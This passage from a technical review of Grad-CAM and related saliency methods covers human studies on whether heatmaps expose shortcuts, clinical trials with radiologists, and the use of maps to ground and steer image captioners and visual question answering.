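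People tend to take a map that covers the expected object as proof that the model had a good reason. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same confirmation bias among researchers, who may judge an explanation method correct because it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Some recent studies still measure mainly this kind of approval. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of a painting they thought relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven kinds of map by how well they matched. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Both studies can show which maps people like, but a map of a model that is wrong could also score well in either.

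### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

In the doctor and nurse case, the researchers were looking for problems. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when the viewer doesn't know what to look for. They planted a shortcut in the training images of a single class, either a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the shortcut to other images switched the label to that class more than 85 percent of the time.

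They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad saliency maps, and others saw results from TCAV, a method that tests whether a named concept, such as stripes, influences a class.

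| Explanation | Median rating of the flawed network, not warned | Median rating of the flawed network, warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The maps lowered the rating from 4 to the middle of the scale, but even people who had been warned about shortcuts did not reject the flawed network. Only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so the result is only indirect evidence about it.

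The maps also raised false alarms. For images with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for a sound network that did not rely on the tag, so a viewer who saw the tag light up could not have told the two networks apart.

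*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It measures how much the explanations of flawed and sound networks differ. Such a difference is necessary for detecting a flaw, but someone with only one network can't measure it.

Birchfield tested Grad-CAM on a network trained with a planted marker, which scored 98.0 percent on marked images and 63.0 percent on clean ones. On marked images, the map's brightest point always fell on the marker. On clean images, it fell where the marker would have been 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a pixel-gradient map. A bright spot where nothing is visible is a useful clue, even for a viewer who has never seen the marker. Birchfield, who knew where the marker was, still concludes that such tools help "only if you know to check".

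### Flaws without a place

A tag or a watermark occupies a few cells of the grid, so a map can point to it. A colour cast covers the whole photograph. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a species from a yellow tint, because one photographer with a badly adjusted camera took most of its training photographs. In a grid of three by three cells, one channel responds to the tint with the value 1 everywhere and has a channel weight of 2. Another responds to the bird with the value 3 in the centre cell and has a weight of 0.2. The Grad-CAM map is then

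$$2\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + 0.2\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.6 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

In a network that ends the way CAM requires, the cells add up to the class score of 18.6, and the tint accounts for 18 of it. Min-max scaling hides this by setting the centre to 1 and every other cell to 0. The overlay then highlights only the bird, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the network had recognised it. Dividing by the maximum instead would leave the other cells at 0.77, which would appear as a haze over the whole photograph, and few people would read that as a colour problem. To find the flaw, somebody has to suspect the tint, remove it from the photograph and run the network again.

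Background blur was the least visible of the shortcuts Adebayo and colleagues studied, and the hardest to detect. None of the saliency methods they tested reliably showed that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Some flaws occur in the same part of an image as legitimate evidence, so a map doesn't separate the two. A map on a bird's wing looks the same whether the network used the wing's pattern, its colour or a lens flare that fell there. The network's reliance on doctors' faces was easier to notice because a face is an odd thing to identify a doctor by. If the network had relied on the wearer's sex, as shown by the cut of the white coat, the map would have highlighted the coat and looked right.

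### Clinicians

Doctors might do better than online workers because they are trained to judge whether a highlighted region makes medical sense. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. McKnight's Senior Living reports that each clinician saw three predictions from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.

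The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not restore it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that even highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The flaw was visible in the image and the clinicians knew enough to recognise it, but nobody had told them to look for bias in the model. Jabbour's account is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

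In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. The participants judged each image first alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the network's diagnosis and confidence. The network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. On the examinations that showed an injury or disease, the participants' accuracy fell from 65.85 percent to 57.62 percent after the heatmap and rose to 72.35 percent after the diagnosis.

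Even when the network was right, the heatmap did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 49.2 percent and rose to 62.6 percent only when participants saw the diagnosis. A heatmap marks a region but does not show whether the network classified the bone as broken, so participants may have had to guess. Students changed their minds after seeing the heatmap in 23.5 percent of cases, compared with 14.3 percent for qualified radiographers. Everyone saw the three stages in the same order, and many took part on their phones, so the exact figures are less informative than the contrast between the heatmap and the diagnosis.

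Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of them. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 reported an increase, and of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But the median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias.

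The more careful studies showed less benefit from heatmaps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with a network's predictions and 88.5 percent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. A third study, which also used Grad-CAM with real patients, reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres, so the setting may matter.

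*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a strongly positive result for Grad-CAM. Three radiologists read 912 images, and with the heatmaps their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, each radiologist read every scan first without the heatmap and then with it, so some of the gain in accuracy and speed may come from seeing the scan a second time.

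In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of them reported a benefit. One showed doctors similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Neither relied on a heatmap alone. Both methods make the reader compare alternatives, which a single map for the predicted class does not require. The two studies had 16 and 10 participants, so larger trials are needed to confirm the benefit.

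## Tracing the words of a caption to places in the image

A single map can go with a classifier's one label, but a caption has many words, some based on the photograph and others mainly on the usual wording of captions. Grad-CAM needs only a number to start from, so the probability of a whole caption, or of one word in it, can replace the class score.

### From a class score to a sentence

For an image $I$ and a caption with the words $w_1$ to $w_T$, the probability of the caption is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum:

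$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, I)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues backpropagated from this number to the last convolutional layer of the captioner's image network. The remaining steps are the same as for a class.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each channel's weight for the caption is the sum of its weights for the individual words. Before the ReLU, the caption's map is therefore the sum of the words' maps, and negative values in one word's map can cancel positive values in another's. Suppose the map for "pizza" has the value 2 on the pizza and −1 on a man, and the map for "man" has −0.5 on the pizza and 1.5 on the man. The caption's map then has 1.5 on the pizza and 0.5 on the man. The man appears a third as bright as the pizza, although he is the only bright region in the map for "man". A separate map for each word avoids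 this mixing, but a long caption needs many maps.

Words that grammar or habit makes nearly certain have little support in the image. If the captioner had only two words to choose from, $w$ and $v$, with scores $S_w$ and $S_v$, the gradient with respect to a feature-map value $A$ would be

$$\frac{\partial \log P_w}{\partial A} = (1-P_w)\left(\frac{\partial S_w}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial S_v}{\partial A}\right)$$

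If the second bracket is 2, the gradient is 1.4 for a word with a probability of 0.3 and 0.02 for a word with a probability of 0.99. After "in front", the word "of" is almost certain whatever the photograph shows, so it adds almost nothing to the caption's map, but rescaling would still make a map for "of" alone look vivid. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* leaves out such words before linking a caption to image regions.

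The gradient for a word such as "pizza" can be small because the captioner predicted it from the preceding words, or because the photograph made it nearly certain. Running the captioner on a blank image with the same preceding words would distinguish the two cases. If "branch" is as probable after "a small bird on a" with the blank image as with the photograph, the photograph contributed little.

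### The first maps for captions

Selvaraju and colleagues used a captioner that combined VGG-16 with a recurrent network, which reads and writes one word at a time and carries a memory from step to step. The captioner received the image once, before the first word, and had no attention mechanism to connect words with places in the image. The maps were still plausible. In one photograph, the map covered every kite and person, although they were small. The same captioner wrote the caption for the pizza photograph, where the map left out the woman whom the caption did not mention.

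Selvaraju and colleagues also tested captions that describe only part of a photograph. *DenseCap* (Johnson, Karpathy and Li, 2016) introduced dense captioning, in which a model finds the notable regions of an image and describes each one. Selvaraju and colleagues took such region captions and computed the gradients of their probabilities in an ordinary whole-image captioner. The resulting maps fell on the regions that the dense captioning model had described, even though the whole-image captioner had never trained on boxes.

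The conference paper supported this only with examples. The longer journal version, Selvaraju (2016), adds a measurement based on five region captions per image. The measurement is the map's average brightness inside the region's box divided by its average brightness outside.

| Map | Brightness inside the box divided by brightness outside |
|---|---|
| Even map | 1.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.32 |
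| Grad-CAM | 3.27 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 6.38 |

Even at a ratio of 3.27, a box that fills 20 percent of the image contains only about 45 percent of the map's total brightness. Some of the effect is unrelated to the caption. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the model's output, still reaches 2.32, probably because dense captioning models describe regions that stand out anyway. Comparing the maps for two region captions of the same photograph would show more directly how much the caption affects where the map is bright.

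The journal version also tests maps for single words, with a different captioner and captions that people had written. It matches 830 words from captions of COCO photographs to the collection's 80 object categories, so that "child" and "woman" both count as "person". For each word, the backward pass starts from that word at its position in the caption, and the pointing game scores the map against the outlines of objects in the matching category. On 1,000 random photographs, the maps hit the named object 30.0 percent of the time, but the paper gives no figure for chance. Since people wrote the captions, the captioner might not have chosen some of these words, and its evidence for them may have been weak.

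Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ to captions as well as classes. Its weighting should help when a caption names several things of different sizes. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2017) addressed a limitation of saliency methods of the time, which could highlight the regions for an object class but could not take a sentence as their target. Its method looks for the links a captioner has learned between regions and words.

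### Answers to questions and human attention

Visual question answering is simpler than captioning because the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, here 1,000. Grad-CAM can use an answer's score just as it uses a class score. In one example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the question is what colour a fire hydrant is. The map for "red" covers the red lower part, the map for "yellow" the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant.

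The maps can also show that an answer was not based on the object it names. When asked what a person was hitting, an AlexNet version of the model answered "tennis ball", but the map did not cover the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model had answered from the context alone.

Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps and human attention maps was 0.136. The human maps came from an existing collection and record where people looked in an image to answer a question about it. Random maps would give a correlation of zero, so the two kinds of map agree only slightly.

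The journal version also compares the maps with the effect of masking parts of the image. The rank correlation was 0.60, against 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. The maps thus agreed much better with what changed the model's answer than with where people looked (0.136). The low correlation with people may be mostly because the model relied on other parts of the image than they did. Tuning the method to raise that correlation might have made the maps more persuasive but less accurate.

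### Which layer of BLIP to use

In models with cross-attention, Grad-CAM makes the map for a word by multiplying the attention weights by their gradients. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* tests how much the gradients help and which of BLIP's 12 layers to use. It compares Grad-CAM with attention alone, both in the caption decoder and in the matching head. The test uses RefCOCO+, a collection of descriptions that people wrote to single out one object in a photograph, and counts a map as correct if it points to that object.

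Grad-CAM from the seventh layer of the matching head was clearly the most accurate. The researchers explain that a word can attend strongly to a patch while the gradient there is close to zero, so the attention has almost no effect on the score. Within the seventh layer, three of the 12 attention heads located objects much better than the others. Averaging all 12 did about as well as the best single head, so a user doesn't have to choose among them.

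This result favours the matching head for locating what a word refers to. A map from that head shows which patches make "sunglasses" fit the image, but the decoder writes the caption and may have produced the word for a different reason.

The same system turns the maps around to find what a caption leaves out. SAM first cuts the photograph into segments. The score of a segment for a word is the sum of the word's map inside the segment, divided by the square root of the segment's area:

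$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{segment}} C_i}{\sqrt{\text{area}}}$$

where $C_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The plain sum would favour large segments, and the average would favour tiny ones with a single bright spot. For example, a segment of 400 pixels with an average value of 0.5 scores 200/20 = 10, and one of 100 pixels with an average of 0.9 scores 90/10 = 9. The system counts a segment as covered by a word if it is among the word's three highest-scoring segments. In COCO photographs of people at dining tables, many segments showing drinking glasses were poorly covered.

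### Training the map to match marked regions

If people have marked the region that a phrase describes, a model can learn to put its map there. Yang, Kafle and colleagues, in *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations*, presented such a training method in 2023 under the name attention mask consistency. They started from ALBEF, a vision-language model that, like BLIP, combines words and patches before it computes a matching score. They computed the Grad-CAM map of the matching score for a phrase and added two penalties to the model's usual training:

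$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \max\left(0,\ \overline{A}_{\text{out}} - \overline{A}_{\text{in}} + 0.1\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{max}} = \max\left(0,\ A^{\max}_{\text{out}} - A^{\max}_{\text{in}} + 0.5\right)$$

Here $\overline{A}_{\text{in}}$ and $\overline{A}_{\text{out}}$ are the map's average values inside and outside the marked region, and $A^{\max}_{\text{in}}$ and $A^{\max}_{\text{out}}$ are the corresponding maximum values. The total penalty is $0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{max}}$.

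Suppose the map has the values 0.6 and 0.2 in the two cells of the marked region and 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 in the four cells outside. The averages are 0.4 and 0.15, which differ by more than 0.1, so the first penalty is zero. The highest values differ by only 0.1, so the second penalty is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.32. Training changes the model's weights until the highest value inside the region exceeds the highest value outside by at least 0.5. The penalties allow the map to highlight only part of the region, which suits boxes, since a box also contains some background.

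The marked regions came from Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 images with boxes, labels and descriptions. Yang and colleagues turned the labels into phrases such as "a brown dog", and added positions such as "on the left" when an image contained several objects of the same kind. They then tested the model with the pointing game on Flickr30k Entities, whose captions have a box for each phrase. The table compares the model with plain Grad-CAM on ALBEF and with VMRM, which chooses among boxes from an object detector.

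| Phrases | Grad-CAM on ALBEF (%) | VMRM (%) | After the new training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.1 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| People | 80.1 | 88.0 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 85.5 | 79.8 | 89.0 |
| Body parts | 63.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 |

The score on body parts rose by 6.5 points, but they remained the hardest kind of phrase. Yang and colleagues left out boxes smaller than 8 percent of the image when they made phrases from labels, so those phrases described few small parts. The pointing game also suits the method because it checks the brightest point, which the second penalty directly trains. With the second penalty alone, the score was 86.56 percent, almost the same as with both penalties.

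Training a model to produce maps that look right makes those maps harder to use as explanations. The penalties can change a map only by changing the model, and the model may have come to rely more on the marked regions. The map also still correctly records the new model's gradients and activations. But Heo and colleagues used the same kind of training to make maps misleading. A good map after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the region, because the training would have rewarded the map whether or not it did.

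The training may remove regions from the map that the model used. For the phrase "the guitar", the original map also covered several other regions. Yang and colleagues think these regions probably helped the model detect the guitar, though a person would not have marked them. If so, the trained map locates the guitar better but is a worse explanation of the original model.

The experiments measure location, so they don't show whether the trained model relies on the marked regions. A more direct test would be to cover the regions and measure how far the matching score falls, before and after training. A second gradient method would be a poor check, because the training may have altered its maps too.

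### Multimodal language models

Recent captions often come from multimodal language models, which put the image patches and the text into one sequence and extend it one token, or piece of text, at a time. Each new token depends on the patches, the user's prompt and everything the model has written so far. In "a duck with a long neck", the map for "neck" may therefore be influenced by "duck" and highlight the whole bird.

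Token Activation Map (TAM), a 2025 method, is meant to correct for this. It estimates how much of a token's map comes from the earlier tokens, removes that part, and filters the remaining noise. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) argue in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* that some of the problem remains. In their example, the TAM map for "duck neck" highlights the wing.

Their own method, PV-TAM, takes the map from a word in the prompt instead of the model's answer. It places the target words directly after the image, reads how strongly each word attends to each patch in the last layer, and averages over the attention heads. It then subtracts a pattern that has little to do with meaning. The sequence contains special markers, such as those for the start and end of the image, and their attention also favours certain patches. If $A^t$ is the map of the target word and $A^s_1$ and $A^s_2$ are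 the maps of the two neighbouring markers, the corrected map is

$$D_t = \max\left(0,\ A^t - \tfrac{1}{2}(A^s_1 + A^s_2)\right)$$

Suppose the word "neck" has attention of 0.5 on the neck, 0.4 on a corner of the image and 0.1 on the sky, and the markers' average attention on those places is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the averages gives corrected values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so little attention remains on the corner.

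Chen and colleagues compared the methods on object parts from PartImageNet. For TAM, they told the model to reply with only the name of the target. The table uses TAM's better variant, the map of the last token in the reply. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL are open models from Alibaba, and 2B and 7B mean roughly 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Brightness on the part, TAM (%) | Brightness on the part, PV-TAM (%) | IoU, TAM (%) | IoU, PV-TAM (%) |
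|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 8.13 | 4.87 | 10.11 | 8.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.29 | 9.67 | 10.13 | 10.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.34 | 7.60 | 10.51 | 7.86 |

Neither TAM nor PV-TAM is consistently better, and both cover parts poorly. An IoU of about 10 percent is far too low for a usable mask. The results also vary by part. On Qwen2-VL-7B, PV-TAM raised the IoU for bottle mouths from 4.0 to 15.6 percent but lowered it for boat sails from 25.4 to 17.7 percent. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TAM did better on both parts.

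PV-TAM's bright spots lay closer to the part on all five models that Chen and colleagues tested. But this measure uses only the nearest of up to five bright spots, so a map with more spots has more chances to score well.

Removing one component at a time suggests that the subtraction matters more than taking the map from the prompt. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of brightness on the part fell from 7.60 to 4.27 percent without the subtraction, but rose to 8.42 percent when Chen and colleagues took the map from the model's answer instead of the prompt. On RefCOCO, a collection of descriptions of whole objects, the share was higher with the prompt, at 8.98 percent against 5.84. The evidence that earlier words in the answer spoil the maps is therefore mixed, at least for short answers. A long caption would be a harder test because more words come before the one being traced. Using the prompt doesn't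 entirely remove the influence of earlier words either, since "neck" still follows "duck".

A map from the prompt can show where "silver bill" fits in a photograph even if the model would never have written those words. When a model does write them, finding out why requires a map computed as it generates the words, or covering the bill to see whether the caption changes.

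## Steering a captioner with Grad-CAM regions

A Grad-CAM map usually explains an output that a model has already produced. Some researchers have instead used the map to steer a captioner, either by pushing its attention towards certain regions during training or by giving it only the highlighted regions when it writes. A useful test of either method is to replace the chosen regions with random ones. If the improvement stays the same, the choice of regions did not cause it.

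### Penalising attention that strays from the map

Many captioners of the late 2010s combined a convolutional image network with a recurrent network that wrote the words. Before each word, an attention module assigned weights summing to 1 to the cells of the feature maps. Training scored only the words, so it didn't directly teach the module which cells to weight for "cat". Li, Ebrahimpour and colleagues (2019), in *Image captioning with weakly-supervised attention penalty*, used Grad-CAM to provide this guidance, so they didn't need people to draw boxes.

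Since a single map for a whole caption mixes all its objects, their method makes a separate map for each noun:

1. A parser picks out the nouns in the captions that people wrote for the training photographs. A hand-made list assigns 413 words to COCO's 80 object categories, so that "kitten" counts as "cat".
2. The researchers train an image classifier to predict which categories a photograph's captions mention.
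3. They compute the classifier's Grad-CAM map for the category of each noun.
4. While the captioner trains, they compare its attention at each noun with that noun's map.

The training loss adds a penalty for the difference to the usual loss for the words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathcal{L}^{\text{word}}_t + \lambda \sum_t \mathcal{L}^{\text{att}}_t, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{att}}_t = -\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\log\hat\alpha_{ti}$$

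Here $\alpha_{ti}$ is the share of the map's brightness in cell $i$ for word $t$, and $\hat\alpha_{ti}$ is the captioner's attention to that cell. A $\lambda$ of 100 worked best. Words without a category add no penalty.

Suppose the map for "cat" puts 0.7 of its weight on the cat, 0.2 on the bed and 0.1 on the wall. If the captioner's attention to those regions is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the penalty is 1.43. If its attention matches the map, the penalty falls to 0.80, the lowest possible value.

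Li and colleagues scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. On COCO, the penalty raised CIDEr only from 95.1 to 95.6. On historical photographs from the genealogy company Ancestry.com, it raised CIDEr from 187.4 to 233.8. Li and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM locates people in old photographs easily because they are usually large and centred, while objects in COCO's complicated scenes are harder to locate.

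They did not train a captioner with random maps for comparison. The historical collection had only about 10,000 photographs with two captions each. With so few examples, any extra penalty might help by keeping the captioner from memorising them. The method also gives no guidance about parts, because COCO's categories are whole objects, so a word such as "beak" has no map.

### HINT and the test with random regions

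Even when a model's attention falls on the right region, its later layers may not use the information from that region. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Taking a HINT* on a visual question-answering model. The rank correlation between the model's attention and the effect of masking image regions was only 0.10, compared with 0.48 for a gradient-based measure similar to Grad-CAM. Their method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), therefore trains the model's gradients to match the regions people consider important.

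The human data came from the collection of attention maps that the original Grad-CAM study had used for comparison. Participants had received a question and a blurred photograph, and had sharpened parts of it until they could answer. The 40,554 maps cover about 6 percent of the training questions. The model works with regions from an object detector, so HINT gives each region $r$ a human score

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

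where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside the region's box. The model's own importance for the region, $\alpha_r$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score over the numbers that represent the region. HINT then penalises every pair of regions that the two measures rank in opposite orders:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r',r)\ \text{misranked}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

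The second term is the ordinary loss for the answer. For the question "What color are the bananas?", suppose people score the bananas 0.8, the fruit stand 0.5 and the wall 0.1, and the model's importances are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Only the bananas and the stand are in the wrong order, so the penalty is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The main test was VQA-CP, which splits questions so that the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport ..." might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that relies on common training answers does badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49 to 46.73 percent. Applying the same ranking penalty to the attention weights instead gave 39.37 percent, no better than the baseline.

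For captions, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the human attention maps with COCO's object outlines, again using only 6 percent of them. The rank correlation between the model's importances and the outlines rose from 0.008 to 0.17. Online workers judged the HINT-trained captioner's maps more reasonable in 49.9 percent of comparisons and the original's in 33.1 percent. The captions barely changed, though. CIDEr (where 1 here equals 100 in the previous figures) rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a test with unusual combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard test.

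In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the question-answering experiment with regions that made no sense. They also tried a method that used no regions and instead pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero on 1 percent of the training data.

| Training | Accuracy on VQA-CP (%) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) |
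|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, regions people used | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, regions people did not use | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, new random regions in every pass | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| No regions, all answers pushed towards zero | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The human maps added at most 0.2 points on VQA-CP. Nearly all the gain came from making the model fit its training data less closely. With HINT, training accuracy fell from 84.0 to 73.9 percent. The model relied somewhat less on which answers were common, which helps on VQA-CP but hurts on ordinary questions. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on ordinary questions, though, from 62.85 to 63.38 percent. Shrestha and colleagues also found small gains when they trained on all the questions, but accuracy fell when they trained only on those with human maps.

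The human regions had some effect on what the model used. With them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones in 29.76 percent of cases, a higher share than with irrelevant or random regions. In the other 70 percent, the model answered correctly while relying most on a less relevant region. Neither captioning experiment tested random regions, so the large gain on the historical photographs may have the same explanation.

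### Plug-and-Play VQA

Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, use the map only when a question arrives, and none of their models needs further training. They combine BLIP with UnifiedQAv2, a language model that answers questions about text and cannot process images. The system works as follows:

1. BLIP's matching head scores how well the question fits the photograph.
2. The system computes a cross-attention map from this score, adds up the values over the words of the question and averages them over the attention heads. Each patch now has one relevance score.
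3. It draws 20 patches at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores.
4. BLIP's captioner receives only these patches and continues the phrase "a picture of". It picks each word at random from the 50 most probable, so the captions vary.
5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has 100 captions, and discards any that an earlier caption already contains word for word.
6. The language model reads the question together with each caption, combines what it has read and writes an answer.

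Tiong and colleagues call the map in step 2 a variation of Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers use the name, points out that such maps lack the original method's channel weights.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what colour a bird's eyes are. Captions of the whole photograph describe a bird of prey on top of a tree, and the system answers "green". With patches of the photograph sampled using the Grad-CAM map, one caption mentions a "white head and yellow eye", and the system correctly answers "yellow".

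The paper compares patches sampled using the Grad-CAM map with random patches and with the whole photograph. VQAv2 is a large collection of questions about everyday photographs, OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and GQA questions require several steps of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Patches given to the captioner | VQAv2, 5 captions | VQAv2, 100 captions | OK-VQA, 100 captions | GQA, 100 captions |
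|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.5 | 58.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 |
| Random | 52.0 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| Drawn from the map | 56.3 | 62.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |

Of the rise from 53.5 to 62.1 percent on VQAv2, 5.1 points come from writing 100 captions of the whole photograph instead of five, and the other 3.5 come from using the map to choose the patches. Random patches do about as well as the whole photograph, so leaving patches out does not help by itself. The map beats random patches by 3.7 points on VQAv2, 1.7 on OK-VQA and 1.9 on GQA, so unlike the human regions in HINT, the map contributes information that random regions do not.

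Other choices affect accuracy at least as much as the Grad-CAM map. Without any captions, the language model scored 33.4 percent on VQAv2, so having captions matters far more than using the map. Accuracy fell from 62.1 to 55.3 percent when the captioner aimed for the most probable sentence instead of choosing words at random, because the captions became repetitive. Varied captions are more likely to include the answer. With 20 captions per question, at least one contained the correct answer for 71.8 percent of questions other than yes-or-no questions, and with 100 captions this rose to 84.0 percent.

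### A question about a beak

Although the map already indicates which patches are relevant, drawing patches at random protects against a badly chosen threshold, especially when the question is about a small part. Suppose the question is "What colour is the bird's beak?" and the photograph has eight patches. The map is brightest on the eye, and the beak's value is only 40 percent of the maximum. For simplicity, the captioner receives one patch per caption.

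| Patch | Relevance score | Chance of being drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 1.0 | 33 |
| Forehead | 0.8 | 27 |
| Beak | 0.4 | 13 |
| Breast | 0.4 | 13 |
| Wing | 0.2 | 7 |
| Branch | 0.2 | 7 |
| Tail | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 3, so a random draw picks the beak with probability 0.4/3. About 13 of the 100 captions therefore receive the beak, and the chance that none does is less than one in a million. A mask cut at 50 percent of the maximum would keep only the eye and the forehead, so all 100 captions would miss the beak. A 30 percent threshold would include the beak, but nobody would know to choose that threshold beforehand.

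Rescaling the map also affects drawing patches at random less than it affects a thresholded mask. If a second method gave the square root of every score, the beak's score would rise to 0.63 and the mask at 50 percent would grow from two patches to four, but the beak's chance of being drawn would rise only from 13 to 16 percent.

Sampling patches by their scores never selects a part that scores zero, and the map gives a patch zero if all its gradients are negative. Sampling also selects irrelevant patches, so in the example about 13 captions describe the breast and 7 the branch. If the beak is black and the breast yellow, the captions have to name the parts, as in "a bird with a black beak" rather than "a black and yellow bird", so that the language model can tell which colour belongs to which part.

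Tiong and colleagues did not compare random drawing with a fixed threshold, so the evidence for its advantage is mainly this arithmetic. *From Images to Textual Prompts*, a follow-up by Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), offers some indirect support. On OK-VQA, their system scored 41.2 percent with 10 patches per caption, 41.8 with 20, 41.6 with 40 and 39.8 with all of them. The score changed little with the number of patches, as one would expect if random drawing does not need a precisely chosen number.

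### Filtering captions and reweighting patches

The follow-up system, Img2LLM, replaces the specialised question-answering model with a general language model. It uses the same map and draws 20 patches in the same way, but BLIP's matching head then scores each caption against the patches it came from, and the system drops captions that score below 0.5. It also turns the remaining captions into sample questions and answers, which give the language model both the content of the image and examples of the task.

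With a language model of 30 billion parameters, accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 57.1 percent with captions of the whole photograph to 58.1 with captions of patches drawn using the Grad-CAM map, and to 59.5 after filtering. The filter reduced the share of questions for which the correct answer appeared in the samples from 82.1 to 80.4 percent, but the remaining text contained fewer irrelevant words. The sample questions had a much larger effect, since the model scored 46.1 percent with captions alone.

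The filter can remove a caption that doesn't fit its patches, but it can't detect patches that are wrong for the question. If the captioner received the branch and wrote "a brown branch", the caption would pass. Subramanian and colleagues reused the map and the drawing step in their program-writing system. When they examined 100 of its wrong answers on questions about sets of images, 31 involved irrelevant captions.

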